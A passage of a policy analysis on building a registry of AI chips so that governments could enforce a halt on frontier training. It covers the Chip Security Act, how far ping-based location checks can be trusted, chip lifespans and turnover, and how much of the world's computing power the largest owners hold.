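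Deciding who may read the register is harder. At a minimum, each government would see the entries for its own territory. It could also share them with other governments or approved researchers, or publish everything. The non-profit proposal favors publication, noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. But reactors are easy to find without a list, whereas a public list of every chip, tenant and building would help thieves, saboteurs and a company's competitors. Publishing totals for each site and limiting individual entries to officials would probably keep most of the benefit. Buyers would still need a way to look up a single identifier to check that nobody had reported the chip stolen or destroyed.

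### Who should keep the register

A national registry is legally enforceable. US arms export rules already require American companies to report transfers of military items, and Convergence Analysis treats those rules as a precedent. It found no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them. The United States could try to do this by expanding its foreign direct product rules, which apply its export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and by cutting off companies that refused to report. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to that much American surveillance, and described the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as severely underfunded. A president could order BIS to set up a registry, but would normally need Congress to pay for it.

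A chipmaker can move faster, because it can write registration into its sales contracts. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of its products. The company did not say when the requirement would start. Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia also visits some customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. Even if each of the monitored GPUs had the computing power of five H100s, they would make up only about 1% of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents.

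Nvidia's register would also cover only Nvidia's chips, and the company earns more when it asks fewer questions about a buyer. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, once said there was "no evidence" that anyone was diverting its chips, but on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Either Nvidia's records had not shown where the chips went, or the company had not looked hard enough. A government should be wary of relying on such records without the power to audit them.

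An international register could cover Huawei's chips too, provided China joined. It would also suit a halt agreed on by several governments, since none of them would have to trust another's private list. But an international non-profit could not search a warehouse or fine anyone, and a treaty could take years to negotiate. The system for nuclear material avoids some of these problems. Each country keeps its own register and shares the data with the IAEA, which audits compliance. In a similar system for chips, makers would supply the first entries, national agencies would enforce the reporting of later ones, and an international body could join once governments had an agreement for it to verify. A country could start its national register now, as long as it used identifiers and data fields that other countries could adopt.

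### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a chip registry in American law is a bill against smuggling, the Chip Security Act. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that supports it, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. If those chips were all H100s running at half their peak speed, they could complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run in about six weeks with 8-bit arithmetic, or about twelve with 16-bit. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents is larger partly because it runs through 2025.

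Counting only the chips in prosecutions would give a lower figure than either estimate, because prosecutions cover only the shipments that investigators caught. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS at the Commerce Department, has said that his bureau catches significant smuggling but worries that this is "just the tip of the iceberg." A government planning a halt cannot treat the number of chips in court cases as the number missing from its records.

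Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern," as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

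The mechanism can be outside the chip, despite its name. Inspectors could visit the customer's site and count the chips, the company could sign a statement (an attestation) that the chips are where they should be, or the chips could send signals that show roughly where they are. Commerce would choose among these options. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who writes as a layperson, points out that any one of them would satisfy the law. Commerce could therefore accept an attestation alone, which would be only as reliable as the company that signed it.

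Rehman also objects to the bill's "periodic" audits. If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. The bill would allow Commerce to order surprise visits but would not require it to.

The revised bill also gives Commerce much more time than the original did.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
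|---|---|---|
| Require security mechanisms for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Require reports of failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Finish an assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may, within 2 years of finishing the assessment |

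If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030, though Commerce could act sooner.

Section 6(c), the part of the bill closest to a registry, would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help governments verify a future treaty as well as catch smugglers. Without section 6(c), Commerce could know that a company had passed its audits but have no list of where the company's chips were.

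In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave his approval on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, the act was not yet law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defense bill but had not released the final text, which could still differ from the March version. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring," which suggests that Commerce would still have a choice of methods.

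### What a location signal can prove

The most demanding option in the bill is a ping, a short message that a chip answers over the internet. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time puts a ceiling on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Internet traffic mostly runs through glass fiber, where light is about a third slower, so the true limit is probably nearer 1,000 kilometers. Beijing is roughly 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take 30 milliseconds even at the full speed of light. The Chinese island of Hainan,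 about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, is also too far away for a 10-millisecond reply.

A slow reply proves much less, because the traffic may have taken a detour or waited in a queue. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Beijing or from a busy data center nearby. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away but cannot speed one up. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted area, but it cannot prove that a chip has left. The reporting rule in the March text fits this limitation because it applies whenever a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has stayed away from forbidden destinations.

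With several servers, officials can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes only a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles through glass fiber and back, so small delays inside the equipment can easily make the estimate less accurate.

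That is usually accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a declared data center or a warehouse across town, or in some places even which side of the Singapore-Malaysia border it is on. Nvidia's software combines reply times with telemetry, the data servers report about their own operation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This may help locate chips more precisely when the customer cooperates.

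A ping also depends on the chip's key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted the key, another device near the server could answer in the chip's place. Offline chips do not answer at all, so it takes a visit to distinguish a crate of spares from a secure data center with no internet connection or a stolen chip with its network cable unplugged. Even knowing a chip's exact location doesn't reveal who is renting it or what they are running on it. A Chinese company, for example, could use chips in a Malaysian data center without moving any of them.

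### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

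Neither side is neutral, since the association was lobbying against the bill and Foster was promoting it with a second-hand account that nobody else has confirmed. Nvidia's actions two weeks later are better evidence. Nvidia evidently thinks location-checking software can do something useful, because it makes overseas customers install it, and more than 100,000 GPUs already run it. That makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general.

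But a location check that is feasible for customers who want to pass it may not catch an owner who has the chip on a workbench and months to tamper with it. Convergence Analysis considered security features built into chips difficult to implement and probably possible to bypass. Supporters of the bill cite working prototypes on Nvidia chips, but a prototype that works on an honest owner's chip doesn't show that the check would withstand tampering. Lawmakers would learn much more from independent attempts to fool the system, with public results, than from further statements.

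The dispute also matters less for the bill than for a halt. Commerce could rely on audits, so the act could work even if pings turned out to be easy to fool. A halt might face more determined tampering. A smuggler's customers mostly want to use their chips without attracting attention, whereas a government hiding a project could assign a whole laboratory to defeating the check.

### From export tracking to a halt-ready registry

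Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, says any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." An official enforcing a halt needs to know which building each chip is in and who runs that building, and most of the chips in question never leave the United States. The Act would not cover those chips, so even perfect enforcement would leave out nearly three quarters of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

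The biggest change would therefore be to register domestic chips, starting at the factory to include those that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Congress would also have to make the optional record in section 6(c) compulsory and add fields to it. Export officials need only a location and an end user, but officials enforcing a halt would also need the chip's model and speed, the cluster it belongs to, the current tenant, and a person at the operator whom they can reach at any hour and who has the authority to stop the work. Tracing chips already in use would take a separate effort.

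The timetable would have to be shorter as well. If the amount of computing power added keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, the industry will add roughly 80 million H100-equivalents in 2027, more than the estimated total at the end of 2026. Waiting a year for the first rules could leave much of the world's computing power to be traced afterward. Recording serial numbers and buyers at sale would take much less time than developing new hardware, so the law could require that first and phase in location checks later.

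Congress would also need to decide what officials may do with the records. Companies that hand over data under a smuggling law could challenge the use of that data to stop lawful work inside the United States. The law should list enforcing a halt as a permitted use, and specify which agency may read the records and whether it may share them with other governments. It would also be sensible to have officials test the system in ordinary times by listing every large cluster and its tenants within a day and then visiting a random sample.

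Even then, a registry would not let officials switch chips off. When Nvidia introduced its tracking software in December 2025, it stressed that the software had no "kill switch," Wccftech reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the license before the chip could connect. If Congress passed the bill, officials could look up a chip and also refuse it permission to operate.

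## Tracing chips already in use, and why their age matters

A registry that started today would miss every chip already sold. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, and sales have grown quickly since. A government could trace these chips through existing records, or wait for new, registered chips to outnumber them and for the old ones to wear out. Waiting costs less and quickly raises the percentage of computing power that the registry covers, but it leaves nearly all of the old chips untraced.

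### Records that could locate old chips

Outsiders can already use public data to estimate how many chips a company has sold. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices and gets 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) through October 2025, compared with the 4 million that Nvidia disclosed. For the newer Blackwell generation, it gets 2.54 million, compared with Nvidia's 3 million. The Blackwell gap alone is over 1 million H100-equivalents, at least twice what any two-year halt in the earlier coverage table could tolerate, so officials would need the invoices and serial numbers.

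An invoice identifies the first buyer, who is often not the user. Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, or through distributors. Officials would have to ask each of these companies for its customer list, then ask those customers whether they still have the chips. Google's and Amazon's chips are easier to trace, because until recently the two companies kept nearly all of them.

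A government could also order every owner above a certain size to declare its chips by a fixed date. Officials could then check the declarations and sellers' invoices against each other, instead of relying on owners to be honest. If Supermicro's records showed 4,000 chips going to a company that declared 3,000, officials could ask that company about the other 1,000.

Lenders can also help trace chips, because many cloud companies borrow against their GPUs. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the credit agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid the companies to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. It also says that companies rarely move a rack once it is installed. A list of collateral from 2024 may therefore still be a good guide to where the chips are.

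Warranty claims could help find large fleets. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that one research cluster replaced 0.82% of its H100s a year. At that rate, an owner of 1,000 chips would need about eight replacements a year, while an owner of 16 would need one every seven or eight years and might never appear in the records. Buyers of smuggled chips are also unlikely to return broken ones to Nvidia.

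Some owners would avoid registering their chips because they bought them from someone who broke export rules. An amnesty would let them register without penalty until a deadline. After that, selling or servicing an unregistered chip would be illegal. The amnesty should cover only chips made before it is announced, so that it doesn't encourage more smuggling. Lawmakers may dislike forgiving smugglers' customers, but they could ask for the seller's name in return. An American amnesty would do little about chips in China, whose owners have no reason to register them.

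Buying old chips back would cost much more than an amnesty, which lets owners keep their chips. Based on Zeoli's figures for rents and running costs, an A100 rented out 70% of the time still earns its owner roughly $4,000–7,000 a year. Few owners would give that up for a token payment.

### How long companies say their servers last

The value of waiting depends on how long chips last, and the answer differs depending on whether lifespan means the period over which chips are depreciated, how long cloud companies keep them in service, or how long they work before they fail.

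Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profits. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, notes that large cloud companies commonly used to assume three or four years and now assume five or six. Alphabet, Google's parent company, moved to six years in 2023, which TechRadar says cut its depreciation by $3.9 billion. Oracle went from five years to six in its 2025 fiscal year, according to a filing quoted in the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Meta moved to five and a half years in January 2025 and expected this to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

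Amazon, by contrast, says in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* that it cut the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five at the start of 2025 because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Cooper adds that Amazon took charges of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early.

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, thinks the assumed lives are too long. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers use lives of four to six years because that is how long they see the hardware last. Cooper is not persuaded that this is fraud. Two companies can honestly use different lives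 for the same server if one plans to replace it sooner, and a company that assumes too long a life will eventually have to report the loss.

Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip that still works does not prove the accounting right. For a halt, it also matters that the chips would still run even if Burry were entirely right about the accounts.

### When an old chip stops paying

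Part of the dispute comes from using two different tests of a chip's economic life. Fortune (2026) describes a strict one, under which a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. That test is right for an investor deciding whether to buy. But an owner cannot recover the purchase price by switching the chip off, and will keep running it as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

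Nvidia's A100 still rents for more than it costs to run. Zeoli reports that Amazon rented it out for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and that it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58. Running one costs about $0.40 an hour, mostly for space in a data center. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. If rents keep falling by 18% a year, as they have so far, the rent would cover an A100's running costs for another five to seven years.

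A company short of electricity might replace its A100s much sooner, because newer chips do more work with the same power. But the old chips would still be profitable for someone with power to spare, so the company might sell them rather than scrap them. A halt could also extend their lives by making new chips scarce and raising chip rental prices. And a government with a secret AI project wouldn't care whether its chips made a profit.

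### How often chips break

The figure people usually quote for physical failure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faults in GPUs and their memory caused 220 unplanned stoppages, or about nine a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli explains that Meta counted interruptions, and a restart fixes most memory errors, so this is not a 9% failure rate.

Actual replacements are much rarer. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days on its Delta system, and replaced four A100s and two H100s. The annual replacement rate was therefore 0.36% for the A100s and the 0.82% already mentioned for the H100s, though the H100 rate rests on only those two replacements. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 27,756 older V100s ran at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a serious memory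 error of the kind the lab tracked.

If 1% of chips failed each year, 94% would still work after six years, and even at the mistaken 9% rate, 57% would. Failures may become more common as chips age, but cloud companies have retired some models after seven to nine years for reasons other than breakdowns. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch.

A government planning a halt should therefore expect chips to last about six years with their first owners and perhaps nine or more with someone determined to keep them running.

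### The turnover model

A simple formula shows how quickly new chips take over. Suppose that yearly production, measured in computing power, grows by a factor g each year, that every chip lasts L years, and that the registry includes every new chip from its first day. After s years, the registered share of working computing power is:

registered share = (1 − g^−s) ÷ (1 − g^−L)

The numerator is production since the registry began, and the denominator is production over the past L years, which includes every chip still working. If production doubles each year and chips last five years, the registry covers 0.5 ÷ 0.97, or 52%, of working chips after one year. If production is flat, the formula reduces to s ÷ L, so the registry covers a fifth of them after one year.

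The table compares Epoch AI's latest growth estimate, 2.5-fold a year, with slower growth and with its older estimate of 3.3-fold.

| Yearly growth in production | Chip life | Registered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 1.5-fold | 6 years | 37% | 61% | 77% |
| 2-fold | 5 years | 52% | 77% | 90% |
| 2.5-fold | 3 years | 64% | 90% | 100% |
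| 2.5-fold | 6 years | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 2.5-fold | 9 years | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3.3-fold | 6 years | 70% | 91% | 97% |

Chips already in use become a small share of the total because the industry makes so many new ones, and wear contributes very little. At today's growth rate, their share falls almost equally fast whether chips last six years or nine. Even a three-year life, which is about what pessimists argue for, adds only four to six percentage points to the drop over the first two years.

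Past sales fit the model fairly well. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through September 2025. A registry started on October 1, 2024, would have covered 70% of that total after one year, and one started a year earlier would have covered 94% after two. These percentages don't account for retired chips. They are probably a little high because the data omit chips from before 2022 and some designers' sales before 2024.

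### Why a high percentage can mislead

Like the 98.5% in Plan A, these percentages don't show how much computing power is missing. Suppose a registry starts in January 2027, when the world has about 53 million H100-equivalents. By January 2030, it would cover 94% of the world's computing power. If chips last six years, only those sold before 2024 would have retired by then, and they account for less than 2 million of the 53 million. More than 50 million unregistered H100-equivalents would still be running.

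The least strict case in the earlier coverage table is a six-month halt that only has to prevent a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Even in that case, one group could hold no more than 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The old chips would have many owners, so comparing their total with this limit overstates the risk, but 50 million untraced H100-equivalents would still be too many for any government to treat as a small remainder.

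Chip turnover helps more if the halt is meant only to stop record-breaking training runs. The record rises as companies install new chips, so a given number of old chips falls further short of it. A halt meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability would require tracing most of the old chips, however long the registry had been running.

Starting early still matters a great deal because it keeps the number of chips that must be traced from growing. The next table is based on 2.5-fold growth, six-year chip lifespans and a halt on January 1, 2030.

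| Registry starts | Unregistered H100-equivalents at the start | Share registered when the halt begins |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 53 million | 94% |
| January 2028 | 135 million | 84% |
| January 2029 | 340 million | 60% |

Each year of delay multiplies the backlog of chips to trace by about two and a half. A registry begun in October 2023 would have had only about 1 million H100-equivalents to trace. The date of a halt matters less than how long the registry has been running by then, and a government can choose when to start the registry even if it cannot predict when it might want a halt.

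### What old chips can still do

One objection to relying on turnover is that old chips can do modern work. The million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through September 2023 could together repeat a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run in about six days at half their peak speed. In practice they would take longer, because they have many owners and nearly a third of their rated computing power comes from A100s and a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market, which lack the 8-bit format that newer chips use for training.

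People are more likely to use a small group of old chips to fine-tune an existing model than to build a new one. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on new data, and it takes far less computing power than building the model did. Someone with fifty A100s, rated at about 16 H100-equivalents in total, could adapt a capable downloadable model for many purposes. A registry that covered 94% of the world's computing power might easily miss those chips, although a halt aimed at frontier training might not need to find them.

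Old chips' share of the world's capacity to run models is shrinking faster than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are especially good at running agents. At least 78% of the capacity to run agents was therefore less than a year old. An official worried about a hidden project running thousands of agents should look for the newest chips first.

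### When chips change hands

Chips may also become harder to trace after their first owners replace them. Hyperscalers keep good records and have reputations to protect, but the dealers who break up their old servers and sell the parts may not. This trade seems small so far. Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that rise in shortages and fall in gluts. Loan terms like CoreWeave's also keep many chips with their original buyers.

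It could grow quickly, though. If first owners keep chips for six years, those sold in 2023, with about 1.3 million H100-equivalents of computing power, will come up for replacement in 2029. Those sold in 2026, with about 33 million, will follow in 2032. If owners replace chips after three years, those dates become 2026 and 2029. The disputed length of server lives therefore matters for a halt because it affects how long officials have to register chips while they are still with owners who are easy to find.

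In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports Linda Li of Re-Teck's argument that companies should plan the next use of AI hardware before they first install it. A government could build on this planning by requiring owners to register each chip before its first resale. Dealers would have a reason to cooperate if buyers could not get service or a license for an unregistered chip.

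### If growth slows

The model also depends on growth continuing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Zeoli reports that the four largest buyers plan to invest about $670 billion in 2026, up from $380 billion in 2025. They may struggle to keep increasing their spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the five hyperscalers would exceed the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter.

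If production stopped growing at the end of 2026 and stayed at that year's level, a registry started in January 2027 would cover about 38% of computing power after one year, 56% after two and 65% after three. Coverage would grow much more slowly than if production kept growing as it does now, but faster than the formula predicts for flat production. The formula assumes that production has been flat for the whole life of the oldest chips, but most of today's chips are new, and the entire stock equals less than two years of production at the 2026 rate.

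A slowdown would also keep the backlog from growing so fast. A year's delay would add 33 million H100-equivalents instead of 82 million. Tracing would then matter more than turnover, but it would be easier.

### Tracing the largest owners first

Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If they handed over complete inventories on the registry's first day, it would immediately cover more than a year of new sales would add at the current growth rate, so waiting for turnover may seem unnecessary.

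Doing both would raise coverage further, to about 88% after a year and 95% after two, if the five companies' share holds and they register their old chips at once. But the remaining 29% of the old stock would come to about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Epoch AI attributes part of this to Chinese companies and much of the rest to an "Other" category that it cannot fully break down, and its ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Officials could probably get the five companies' inventories within months, but nearly all of the tracing after that would involve owners about whom there is little public data.

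## Starting with the companies that own most of the chips

If the five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) cooperate, willingly or under compulsion, a government can start preparing for a halt long before it has found every smaller owner. But the company that owns a chip often does not run the building that houses it or decide what it computes, so officials also need to know what each company can stop.

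### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

None of the five publishes a list of its AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates each chip designer's total sales and divides them among the buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to the companies that designed them. For Nvidia's chips, it uses Nvidia's statements that the largest cloud companies provide about half of its data center revenue. It splits that revenue using analysts' estimates, then checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%.

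Google is the largest owner of AI chips because it has so many of its own TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of that. Meta has about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together have roughly 7 million.

The estimate for Google's TPUs alone ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million, a difference larger than Anthropic's entire estimated use at the time. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. Epoch AI defines ownership loosely, as control of the chips, so some chips it assigns to one company partly belong to outside investors. It does not track which countries the chips are in, and its totals leave out Nvidia's unsold inventory.

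### Owners, hosts and users

A chip's owner controls the hardware, its host runs the building, and its user decides what it computes. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, these are different companies. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, and OpenAI uses the chips but owns neither them nor the site. Whoever runs the building could cut its power, and Oracle could end OpenAI's access. OpenAI could stop a training run while continuing to answer ChatGPT users, and it may be the only company that knows which chips are doing which job. Officials would therefore probably start with an order to the user, and turn to the owner if the user refused.

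Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again to its own customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in their own services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may have no operational control over the chips involved.

The next table gives Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of how much computing power five leading American developers used at the end of 2025.

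| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI |

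The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 31% of the computing power sold by then and 38% of what was probably running. They vary in quality. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing uses, but the Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. In that memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of its own, while Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The Google and Meta figures are uncertain because neither company says how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

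The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI own nearly all of this hardware. Together, these seven companies could stop most of the work at all five developers, even if OpenAI and Anthropic refused to cooperate. Officials would have to reach all seven at about the same time, because each developer has several suppliers. In 2026, Anthropic added xAI and CoreWeave, and OpenAI added Amazon.

However, Google, Meta and xAI use slightly more than half of the 6.1 million, and they mostly run their own chips. If Google refused to stop a training run at DeepMind, no separate cloud company could cut it off. To enforce a halt at these three companies, officials would need to rely on the threat of penalties or go to the data centers in person.

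### What officials could ask for first

A small office can deal with seven companies. It could begin by asking each one to list its chips by building, model and cluster, and to name the host and any large tenant. The companies probably already have most of this information in their purchase, maintenance and billing records. They should also list the chips they rent from others, so that officials do not count them twice.

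Cloud companies would also have to identify their large customers, as banks do. This should be manageable if the rule applies only to large rentals. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI assumes for an H100, 1,000 chips cost about $17.5 million a year, and a cloud company presumably knows something about anyone who pays that much. But it doesn't know what the same customer rents elsewhere. Someone who wanted to stay below a 1,000-chip threshold could rent 900 chips from each of five companies, and only an agency that received reports from all five would notice. Resellers would have to report their customers too, or many tenants could hide behind a single large account.

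Each company would also name an officer who can be reached at any hour, as a halt-ready registry requires, with deputies for nights and holidays. The officer would need the authority to act in every subsidiary and to suspend a customer's service without waiting for a contract dispute to end. Naming this officer costs very little, and without one the first hours of a halt might be spent finding out whom to call.

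Finally, the companies would preserve logs of which customer had which chips, when large jobs started and stopped, and how much data moved between sites. If a tenant stopped a run on the day of the order and resumed it with another company, officials could use the logs to work out how many chips to look for, though the logs would not always show what a job was for.

### Powers the US government has and lacks

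The US government could probably compel an inventory under existing law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct assessments of the country's industrial base, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defense, Newsroom America reported. A survey of seven chip owners would be far smaller. A closer precedent is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the act to make companies report the location and computing power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

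The Defense Production Act is a weak basis for a permanent system because Congress has to keep renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives its expiration date as September 30, 2026. The administration was still invoking the act in October, when CBS News reported on a plan to use it to increase fuel production. However, it had lapsed for part of the previous fall. The act also doesn't let the government take the chips. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense.

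A lesser-known provision of the act might help identify customers. It lets the president set up voluntary agreements among companies, including agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law. Cloud companies could perhaps use one to compare lists of large customers and catch those who split their rentals across providers.

No federal rule yet requires cloud companies to identify such customers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024, but AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as never enacted. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities and report foreigners who train large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Because the rule concerns foreign customers, it would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic. Their identities are already known, but enforcing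 a halt would require tracking what they rent.

Foreign tenants matter too. Oracle's customers include ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips but largely not their rental. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, is meant to address this. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily. That may encourage companies that already want to report, but it would not produce a complete list of tenants.

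The government's power to order a stop is less clear. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied inside and outside the United States, and that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic announced the cutoff the same day.

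The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce inform a company by private letter that it needs an export license for a particular activity. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

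The episode is good evidence that a large developer can act on an order within hours, but much weaker evidence that officials could order a halt in the same way. Export controls restrict what foreigners can get, and it isn't clear they would stop an American company from training a model in Texas with American staff. The June order shut out Americans too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. With better customer identification, it could have kept serving Americans, and the order would have stopped much less. A halt on domestic training would need a law specifying what officials may suspend and when.

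### How coverage rises as more owners join

The next table adds owners one at a time, using Epoch AI's estimates and a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It assumes that each owner provides a complete and honest inventory.

| Owners added | H100-equivalents | World total covered so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% | 5.8 million |
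| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 75% | 4.9 million |
| xAI | 550,000 | 78% | 4.4 million |
| Tesla | 120,000 | 79% | 4.3 million |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | About 1 million | 84% | 3.3 million |
| Holders of chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 87% | 2.6 million |

CoreWeave and xAI are well worth adding, since these two inventories raise coverage by seven percentage points. Each company after that adds very little. Tesla, one of the largest remaining owners with a public figure for its chip holdings, adds less than one point.

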